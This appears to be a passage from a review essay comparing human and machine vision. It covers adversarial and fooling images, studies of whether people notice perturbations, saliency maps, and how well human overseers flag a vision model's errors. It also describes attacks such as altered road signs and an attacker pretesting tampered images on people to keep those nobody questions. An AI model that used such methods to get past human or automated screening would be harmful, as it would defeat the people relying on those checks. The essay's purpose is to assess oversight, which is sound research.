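Zhou and Firestone offer another reason why the machine's answers seem stranger than they are. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog, or that a snakeskin shoe looks like a snake, without thinking that it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express that difference, because it can only pick the label that fits best. On this view, AlexNet's "bagel" means something like "more like a bagel than like anything else on the list", which many people would accept.

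The argument works well for fooling images. Buckner points out that there is usually no fact about what an artificial image "really" depicts, so saying that AlexNet was wrong to label the golden blob a bagel means only that people would not call it one.

The idea that classifiers merely pick the label on their list that looks best to people does not explain their errors on perturbed images. The network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" even though "panda" was on its list. The idea also fails for natural adversarial images, such as the alligator that classifiers labelled "cliff". Buckner's remark about missing facts also seems too broad for perturbed images, since a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a change that nobody can see.

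The lack of a suitable answer does not fully explain fooling images, because giving networks a "none of these" option has only partly helped. An extra label for fooling images helped Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet network but not their digit network, and Bendale and Boult's "unknown" answer still misses images pushed towards a similar label. People used a "none of these" option in Borji's small pilot, which tested pictures that the network still labelled correctly. Such an option would probably narrow the gap between people and machines for some fooling images, but it would not help with the panda.

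Experimenters could help separate the two judgements by asking people how confident they are in each. A person may be sure that "bagel" is the best label available and equally sure that the picture does not show a bagel. Firestone compares AlexNet's high confidence to certainty about the best available label. For many images, though, people seem to lack even that certainty, since they spread their choices among the competitive labels.

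Zhou and Firestone suggest treating a group's choices as votes and passing them through softmax, which could give people "high confidence" too. But this calculation cannot show that people are as confident as the network, because the result depends almost entirely on whether the votes are entered as counts or proportions. If 60 people choose one label and 40 choose another, softmax applied to the raw counts makes the first label about 485 million times as probable as the second (*e* to the power of 20). Applied to the proportions, 0.6 and 0.4, it makes the first label only about 1.2 times as probable.

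### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target if the noise is visible, the image is robust to changes such as rotation and also works on other systems, and the system under attack matches human accuracy on a wide array of images.

The table sets the main apparent counterexamples against these conditions.

| Images | People's response | Visible noise? | Robust and transferable? | System as accurate as people? |
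|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda perturbed towards "gibbon" | Probably see no gibbon | No | Not robust to rotation | Doubtful |
| Fooling images for a digit network | 10–14% agreement with ten options | Yes | Not established | No, it reads only digits |
| New static images for AlexNet and ResNet-18 | Chance | Yes, though the important pattern may not be | Not established | No for AlexNet, doubtful for ResNet-18 |
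| Patterned images that fool at least nine of ten networks | Above chance with random labels, slightly below with competitive ones | Yes | They transfer, but robustness is untested | No for some of the ten |
| Recoloured 3D objects | About 60% agreement with two options | Yes | Robust to viewpoint, but made for one network | Closest, on standard photographs |

None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions, so none refutes the conjecture. The last two come nearest, and the agreement in both is weak, which is some evidence against the conjecture. Zhou and Firestone's supporting example is a sticker that looks quite like a toaster and makes networks label a banana "toaster".

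The conjecture applies only to networks that are accurate on a very wide array of images, so almost no result with the networks in these experiments could count against it. Even ResNet-50, which does well on standard photographs, fails on nearly all of ImageNet-A, which people find easy. Those images were chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, but they still show that its accuracy does not extend to a very wide array of images. On a strict reading, perhaps none of the tested networks qualifies, and the conjecture has not yet been properly tested.

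The conjecture also applies only to noise, not to errors caused by a change of colour or an odd angle, such as a network labelling an overturned school bus "snowplow".

### Performance and competence

Even a clear failure by people or networks can be misleading, so Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). A native speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory, whereas someone who has never learned Mandarin cannot follow a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language. Firestone objects that researchers who compare people with machines often infer a difference in knowledge from a difference in behaviour.

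Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, such as blurred vision, and giving people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels. When neither is suitable, Firestone recommends adapting the task to humans and machines separately. For example, Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognize an aeroplane from a small crop of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the crop is slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declines gradually. When other researchers chose crops to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too, so the difference no longer looked basic.

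Some differences survive such checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to say whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Eyesight and missing labels cannot explain this, so Firestone counts it as a deep difference. Kim and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of feedback, because the networks pass information in only one direction. But in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use a case study of visual reasoning to argue that feedback may not be necessary. So even when a difference survives fair testing, the first explanation proposed for it may be wrong.

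A hard test can hide what people know, and the clearest demonstration comes from research on hearing. Earlier researchers had run computer-generated speech through a program that removes the sound features a speech recognizer doesn't need. The software still recognized the commands, but no listener could transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone made clips by the same method and gave people easier tasks, each with two possible answers. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments, and 56 to 83 per experiment remained after checks on attention and sound quality.

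| Experiment | Question | Correct | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which clip is speech, this one or the same one played backwards? | 70.6% | 41% |
| 2 | Is this single clip speech? | 62.2% | 24% |
| 3 | Which word comes next in this familiar phrase? | 67.6% | 35% |
| 4 | The same, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% | 36% |
| 5 | What is the answer to this sum? | 64.6% | 29% |

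In Experiment 3, people might hear "It is no use crying over spilled" and choose between "milk" and "medicine". The options could have helped them make out the words, so in Experiment 4 people saw the options only after the clip finished. Those who answered without replaying it were right 69.8% of the time.

Experiment 5 used problems such as "six minus two", where someone who misses one word usually can't work out the answer. Someone who made out only "minus" could guess that the smaller answer was more likely. But when that guess would have been wrong, people still chose correctly 67.8% of the time.

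People evidently understood some of what they could not transcribe, but there was also plenty they did not understand. Experiments 3 and 4 used the 20 phrases that people in Experiment 2 had most often classified correctly, so typical clips would probably have produced lower scores. The recognizer was also not a neural network, which limits what the results can show about neural networks.

A more basic difference from adversarial images is that the clips began as real speech, so the recognizer and the listeners who understood them were right about the words, whereas a machine that labels the golden blob a bagel is wrong. The speech experiments show that people can understand a damaged message, but not that they share a machine's errors.

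They also do little to counter the competitive-label result, because that experiment already used a forced choice. Lepori and Firestone themselves write that a difference becomes more credible if it survives a sensitive test. They add that if people consistently preferred another label for the "baseball" image, this would be stronger evidence that people and the network represent it differently.

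Researchers now apply the same distinction to AI systems more broadly. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's argument alongside work showing that extra task demands can hide a model's abilities. Comparisons can also be unfair because they score machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." In the 2026 experiment with robust networks, two people looking at the same image chose the same label 81% of the time, so that is a fairer target for a network than 100%.

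### How deep is the difference?

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorize objects in "fundamentally different ways". Their evidence is that people found nothing in some of the images, see but ignore some features, and agreed with one another more than with the networks. They accept that people use superficial features too, but consider the effect small. They think a good model of human vision would identify objects mainly by shape and by how the parts relate to one another, whatever the object's size or position. They expect such a model to avoid the networks' bizarre errors and to be subject to human visual illusions.

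Firestone describes an experiment that makes the word "fundamentally" look too strong. Ordinary networks tend to label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people see an oddly textured cat. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with scrambled textures, so that only shape could identify the object, and those networks labeled such images as cats. The original networks could have learned to use shape, but they could classify their training pictures without it. Agreement improved after adversarial training, which also suggests that some of the gap comes from training.

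This shows that the gap can shrink, but a network that can learn a more human strategy doesn't necessarily use one. Researchers were already proposing networks like those in the original experiments as the best models of human vision. Dujmović and colleagues are right that anyone who makes that proposal has to explain why such a network can assign a label with near-total confidence when people find that label no better than three others.

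## Can human intuition help decide when to trust a vision model?

Human intuition can help an overseer choose which of a vision model's answers to check, but it is a poor way to detect errors when they are rare. An overseer is anyone responsible for catching the model's mistakes, such as a driver in a partly automated car or a clerk who reviews automatically sorted photographs. The overseer has to suspect that the model is wrong about a picture, work out how the model classified it, and then act, perhaps by braking or asking a colleague to look.

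The experiments tested different steps. Nartker and colleagues tested suspicion by asking participants which photographs a machine would misclassify. Zhou and Firestone's 2019 experiments tested only the guess about the label, since participants already knew that every answer was surprising. Folke and colleagues tested suspicion and guessing together, because anyone who didn't suspect an error chose the true label and so got the machine's label wrong. None of these experiments tested action, because participants just clicked a button and moved on to the next picture.

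Guessing the model's label matters less for oversight than the amount of research on it suggests. An overseer can often read the model's answer on a screen, and someone who sees an alligator labeled "cliff" can spot the error without knowing how networks work. Guessing the label matters when the answer is hidden, as it may be in a moving car. Zhou and Firestone imagine someone altering a 45 speed limit sign so that a car reads 75 and accelerates. A driver who notices only that the sign looks odd doesn't know whether the car will speed up or stop suddenly.

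### Thirty-five errors among 320 flags

In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who can't see the model's answers flags 35 of the 50 errors (70%) but also 285 of the 950 correct answers (30%), so only 11% of the 320 flags are errors.

This overseer has some insight, with a d′ of about 1.05. If they saw pairs of pictures, one misclassified and one not, they would pick the misclassified one about 77% of the time, which would count as a clear success in a two-option experiment. But if they had to predict whether each of the 1,000 answers was right, they would make 700 correct predictions, while someone who always trusted the model would make 950.

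The share of flags that are real errors is

bH / [bH + (1 − b)F],

where *b* is the model's error rate, *H* the share of errors that the overseer flags and *F* the share of correct answers that they flag. The table keeps *H* at 70% and *F* at 30% and changes only the error rate.

| Model's error rate | Flags per 1,000 images | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
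| 1% | 304 | 7 | 2% |
| 5% | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| 30% | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| 67% | 567 | 467 | 82% |

Experimenters usually include many model errors so that they have enough to measure. In the belief projection experiment with the "robot", two thirds of the answers were wrong. The same person's warnings about errors would seem reliable in that experiment but very unreliable with a model that is right 99% of the time.

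The flags still have some use. Checking the 320 flagged images catches 35 of the 50 errors, whereas checking 320 images at random would catch about 16. However, it also means about eight needless checks for every error caught, which may be reasonable if a check is a second look at a photograph but would be dangerous if it meant braking hard on a motorway.

An overseer who is more cautious about flagging answers raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Folke and colleagues' unaided participants predicted about 26% of the errors and wrongly expected an error on 3% of the correct answers. At those rates, the overseer would flag about 42 answers. Thirteen of them, nearly a third, would be real errors, but the other 37 errors would go unnoticed.

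Pooling several people's judgements would help if they judged independently. With the original rates of 70% and 30%, a majority vote of five people would raise the share of real errors among the flags from 11% to 21%, and a vote of 15 to about half. In practice the gain would be smaller, since people tend to find the same pictures odd.

### Do people notice tampering?

An overseer may also become suspicious because a picture looks altered. An altered appearance is weaker evidence of an error than it seems, since some alterations don't cause errors and models also misclassify some unaltered photographs. People's ability to notice alterations varies too much from one alteration to another for a single figure to describe it.

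Whether people notice a perturbation depends partly on its size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reports an experiment in which 330 people mostly missed the smallest perturbations of bird photographs but caught more than 80% of those at an epsilon of 8/255. In a 2026 experiment with the same epsilon, participants caught only 27.4%.

In the first experiment, each participant saw every bird five times, once untouched and four times perturbed, which made detection easier because they could compare versions. Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, so a person who answered "perturbed" every time would have caught all of them. Participants missed most of the small changes, so they weren't doing that. But a detection rate above 80% is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

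*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) does give both rates. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them altered to mislead vision-language models, and knew that they were looking for alterations. The last three columns are new calculations from the published rates.

| Epsilon | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct flags if half are altered | Correct flags if 5% are altered | Correct flags if 1% are altered |
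|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 95% | 53% | 18% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 80% | 17% | 4% |

At the larger epsilon, people missed more than half of the altered pictures but rarely flagged a clean one, so their flags were fairly reliable. At the smaller epsilon, they caught fewer altered pictures and wrongly flagged more than three times as many clean ones, perhaps because people who can't find obvious signs of tampering start to mistake ordinary blur and grain for it.

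In a second experiment in the same paper, ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four kinds of alteration, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They were told that only half the pictures were altered, but all 40 were. They selected 84% of the pictures with one kind of alteration, 54% with another, and 30% and 32% with the other two. Because everyone had to select half the pictures, these rates would average 50% no matter how well people could see the alterations. The rates therefore rank the alterations by visibility but don't measure how often people would notice each one.

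Fazlija and colleagues used ratings instead of a yes-or-no answer in their SCOOTER tests. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To pass, a kind of alteration had to have an average rating within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. All six kinds failed, with averages between −1.69 and −0.52, while real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03.

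These participants were probably better at spotting altered images than typical overseers. Fazlija and colleagues excluded people who failed a colour vision test or misidentified the modified picture in two or more of six practice pairs. The alterations also had no limit on pixel changes, so they could be much more conspicuous than a faint perturbation.

Even so, subtle tampering made participants slower and less sure of unaltered photographs. In four of the six experiments, these photographs averaged between about 0.9 and 1.0. The averages fell to 0.59 and 0.72 in the other two, which used the alteration that people found hardest to spot and another fairly subtle one. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others.

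Fazlija and colleagues conclude that how often an alteration fools the classifier is unrelated to how visible it is. Their six results seem slightly more encouraging for a human overseer, because the alteration that fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of the pictures, was also the easiest for people to spot, and the hardest to spot worked on only 8%. But six cases are few, and an attacker can choose to use only the pictures that worked.

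### Does extra information help people predict errors?

If unaided intuition is weak, showing people something about how the model works might improve it. Glasgow and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorted pictures into baseball and not baseball. Their 149 participants predicted whether it would classify each of 60 pictures correctly, in three blocks of 20, and learned its answer each time. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, the pictures closest to it in the classifier's internal feature space.

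| Correct predictions out of 20 | No neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, before anyone saw neighbours | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference in the last block is far too large to be due to chance. But the classifier was right about 14 pictures in every block, so a person who always trusted it would have scored 14. After 40 pictures of practice, people with extra information scored about a third of a picture more than that, and people without it never reached 14. The classifier was more than 90% accurate on its full collection, so a person who always trusted it on an ordinary batch of 20 would score 18 or more, which is much harder to beat.

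Neighbours helped most when they belonged to the category the classifier chose, and misled people when they didn't. They also affected people's own judgements of the pictures. Before each prediction, participants said whether the picture showed baseball. The group with neighbours answered correctly 98.9% of the time in the first block, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. For one picture, accuracy was 56% with neighbours and 99% without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures a little as the machine classified them, which is the reverse of belief projection.

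That side effect could do more harm than the help does good, because an overseer's own judgment of the picture is usually the best check available. The group without neighbours was right about baseball 98.1% of the time. Suppose an overseer this accurate saw the model's answers in the 1,000-image example, had only two categories to consider, and flagged every disagreement. They would catch about 49 of the 50 errors and raise about 18 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be real errors. At 93% accuracy, the share drops to about 41%. These estimates assume that people don't tend to make mistakes on the same pictures as the model, and the check requires someone to look at every picture, which defeats much of the purpose of having the model.

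Saliency maps have also had mixed results. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, reused the 89 pictures from Folke and colleagues' experiment and again asked people to predict whether the classifier would choose the true label or another. The 41 participants who saw no maps expected the true label on 73% of trials, but the classifier gave it on only 34%. The 46 who saw maps predicted the classifier's errors more accurately, by about 14 percentage points, but were about three points less accurate when the classifier was correct.

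The paper also offers an account of how people read a map. They start from what they would call the picture, then compare the map with the region they themselves would have marked to justify each label. In symbols, the probability they give to a label *c* is proportional to

P(c) × e^(−λ(1 − s)),

where P(c) is the probability they gave it before seeing the map, *s* is the similarity between the map and the region they would have marked for *c*, and λ sets how much that similarity counts. One picture in the experiment offered "toaster" and "quill". With invented numbers, someone might start at 80% for "toaster" and 20% for "quill". If the map has a similarity of 0.3 to their region for "toaster" and 0.8 to their region for "quill", and λ is 4, the map favours "quill" by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Their probability for "quill" rises to about 65%.

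To test this, Yang, Folke and Shafto had other people mark the regions and used the drawings to predict the answers of those who saw maps. Across pictures, the predicted and actual answers had a correlation of 0.86. If the account is right, a map helps people predict the network's answer only when it resembles something a person would have drawn. When a network relies on an odd patch of background, even an accurate map may not help people, or may lead them to the wrong label. With maps, people's predictions got worse for 33 of the 89 pictures.

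The overall benefit again depends on how often the classifier fails. If the error rate were 5% instead of two thirds, a gain of 14 points on errors would add 0.7 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of three points on correct answers would subtract nearly 2.9. The three-point loss is small and may partly be due to chance, but at a 5% error rate even a one-point loss would outweigh the gain.

In another study, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), saliency maps lowered people's accuracy even though every machine answer was wrong. Online workers saw a picture and its correct label, were told that an algorithm had mislabeled it, and tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the picture, made by three methods. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73%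 with them. In the second, which used the same 200 pictures for both groups and kept the workers separate, accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

The workers without maps did well compared with the 20% expected from guessing, but the four other options were drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain", that label is easy to guess when the other options include a fish and a trombone.

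Maps reduced accuracy most when the object resembled the wrong label overall and when the classifier had relied on the setting, as with the bathroom. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% for overall resemblance and from 59% to 41% for setting. Maps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had used only part of an object or picked out a different object, though the gains could be due to chance. A map that highlights a small region may distract people from an overall resemblance they would otherwise have noticed.

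These results may differ because the experiments tested different steps of oversight. In Yang and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people didn't know which answers were errors, so a strange-looking map could make them suspicious and steer them away from the true label. Shen and Huang's workers already knew the answer was wrong and only had to guess what it was, which they did worse with the maps. Maps may therefore be better at making people suspect an error than at helping them identify the model's wrong answer. The two experiments also used different kinds of maps and different answer options, and either difference could explain the conflict.

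### Drivers and altered signs

Few studies have looked at people overseeing a vision model in a realistic setting. In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues studied drivers' beliefs about a maliciously altered stop sign. *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs*, a follow-up with other road signs and several kinds of attack, reports that those drivers overestimated the AI's ability to identify the stop sign. Belief projection would produce this result. A driver who can still read "STOP" has no obvious reason to think the car can't, so they never become suspicious and never try to guess the AI's classification or act.

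Drivers step in when they see the car make a mistake. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of FSD Beta, Tesla's driver-assistance software. One often had to take over because the software didn't recognize "turn on red" signs. Another slammed on the brakes when the car set off from a stop sign into oncoming traffic.

The driver who braked only needed to know where the car was going, not what the software had detected. The car's direction is a much more reliable cue than a hunch about a sign, but it comes late. The driver who knew about the "turn on red" signs could be ready earlier because the same failure had happened before. This fits the earlier experiment with the question-answering network, where feedback on its actual answers helped people a great deal. Knowing about past failures wouldn't help with an altered sign the driver hasn't seen before.

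### Screening images before a model goes into use

People could also screen images without time pressure, before anyone relies on the model. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* comes close to recommending such checks. It argues that small perturbations are more dangerous because operators can't spot them, whereas even untrained operators can usually identify the cause of a failure at an epsilon of 8/255. The 27.4% detection rate at the same epsilon suggests that the claim about untrained operators is too optimistic.

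Human screening for tampered images is vulnerable to an attacker who first shows candidate pictures to a few people and keeps the ones that nobody questions. Adding an automatic screener may not solve this problem. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the same pictures that people had judged, at a cost of less than a fifth of a cent per picture. It gave negative ratings to about 90% or more of the images for each of four kinds of alteration, but to only 29% for the kind that people found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but a screener that has trouble with the same images as people adds the least protection against the alterations that people are most likely to miss.

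Screening makes more sense for finding a model's ordinary mistakes. A developer can ask people which photographs look likely to confuse the model, then test it on those. A false alarm then leads to one extra run instead of an emergency stop, so the 285 false alarms in the 1,000-image example would hardly matter. People seem reasonably good at this, since Nartker and colleagues' participants could pick out the pictures that machines get wrong.

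The developer would still have to test pictures that nobody flagged, because people relying on intuition would probably miss errors like the alligator labelled "cliff".
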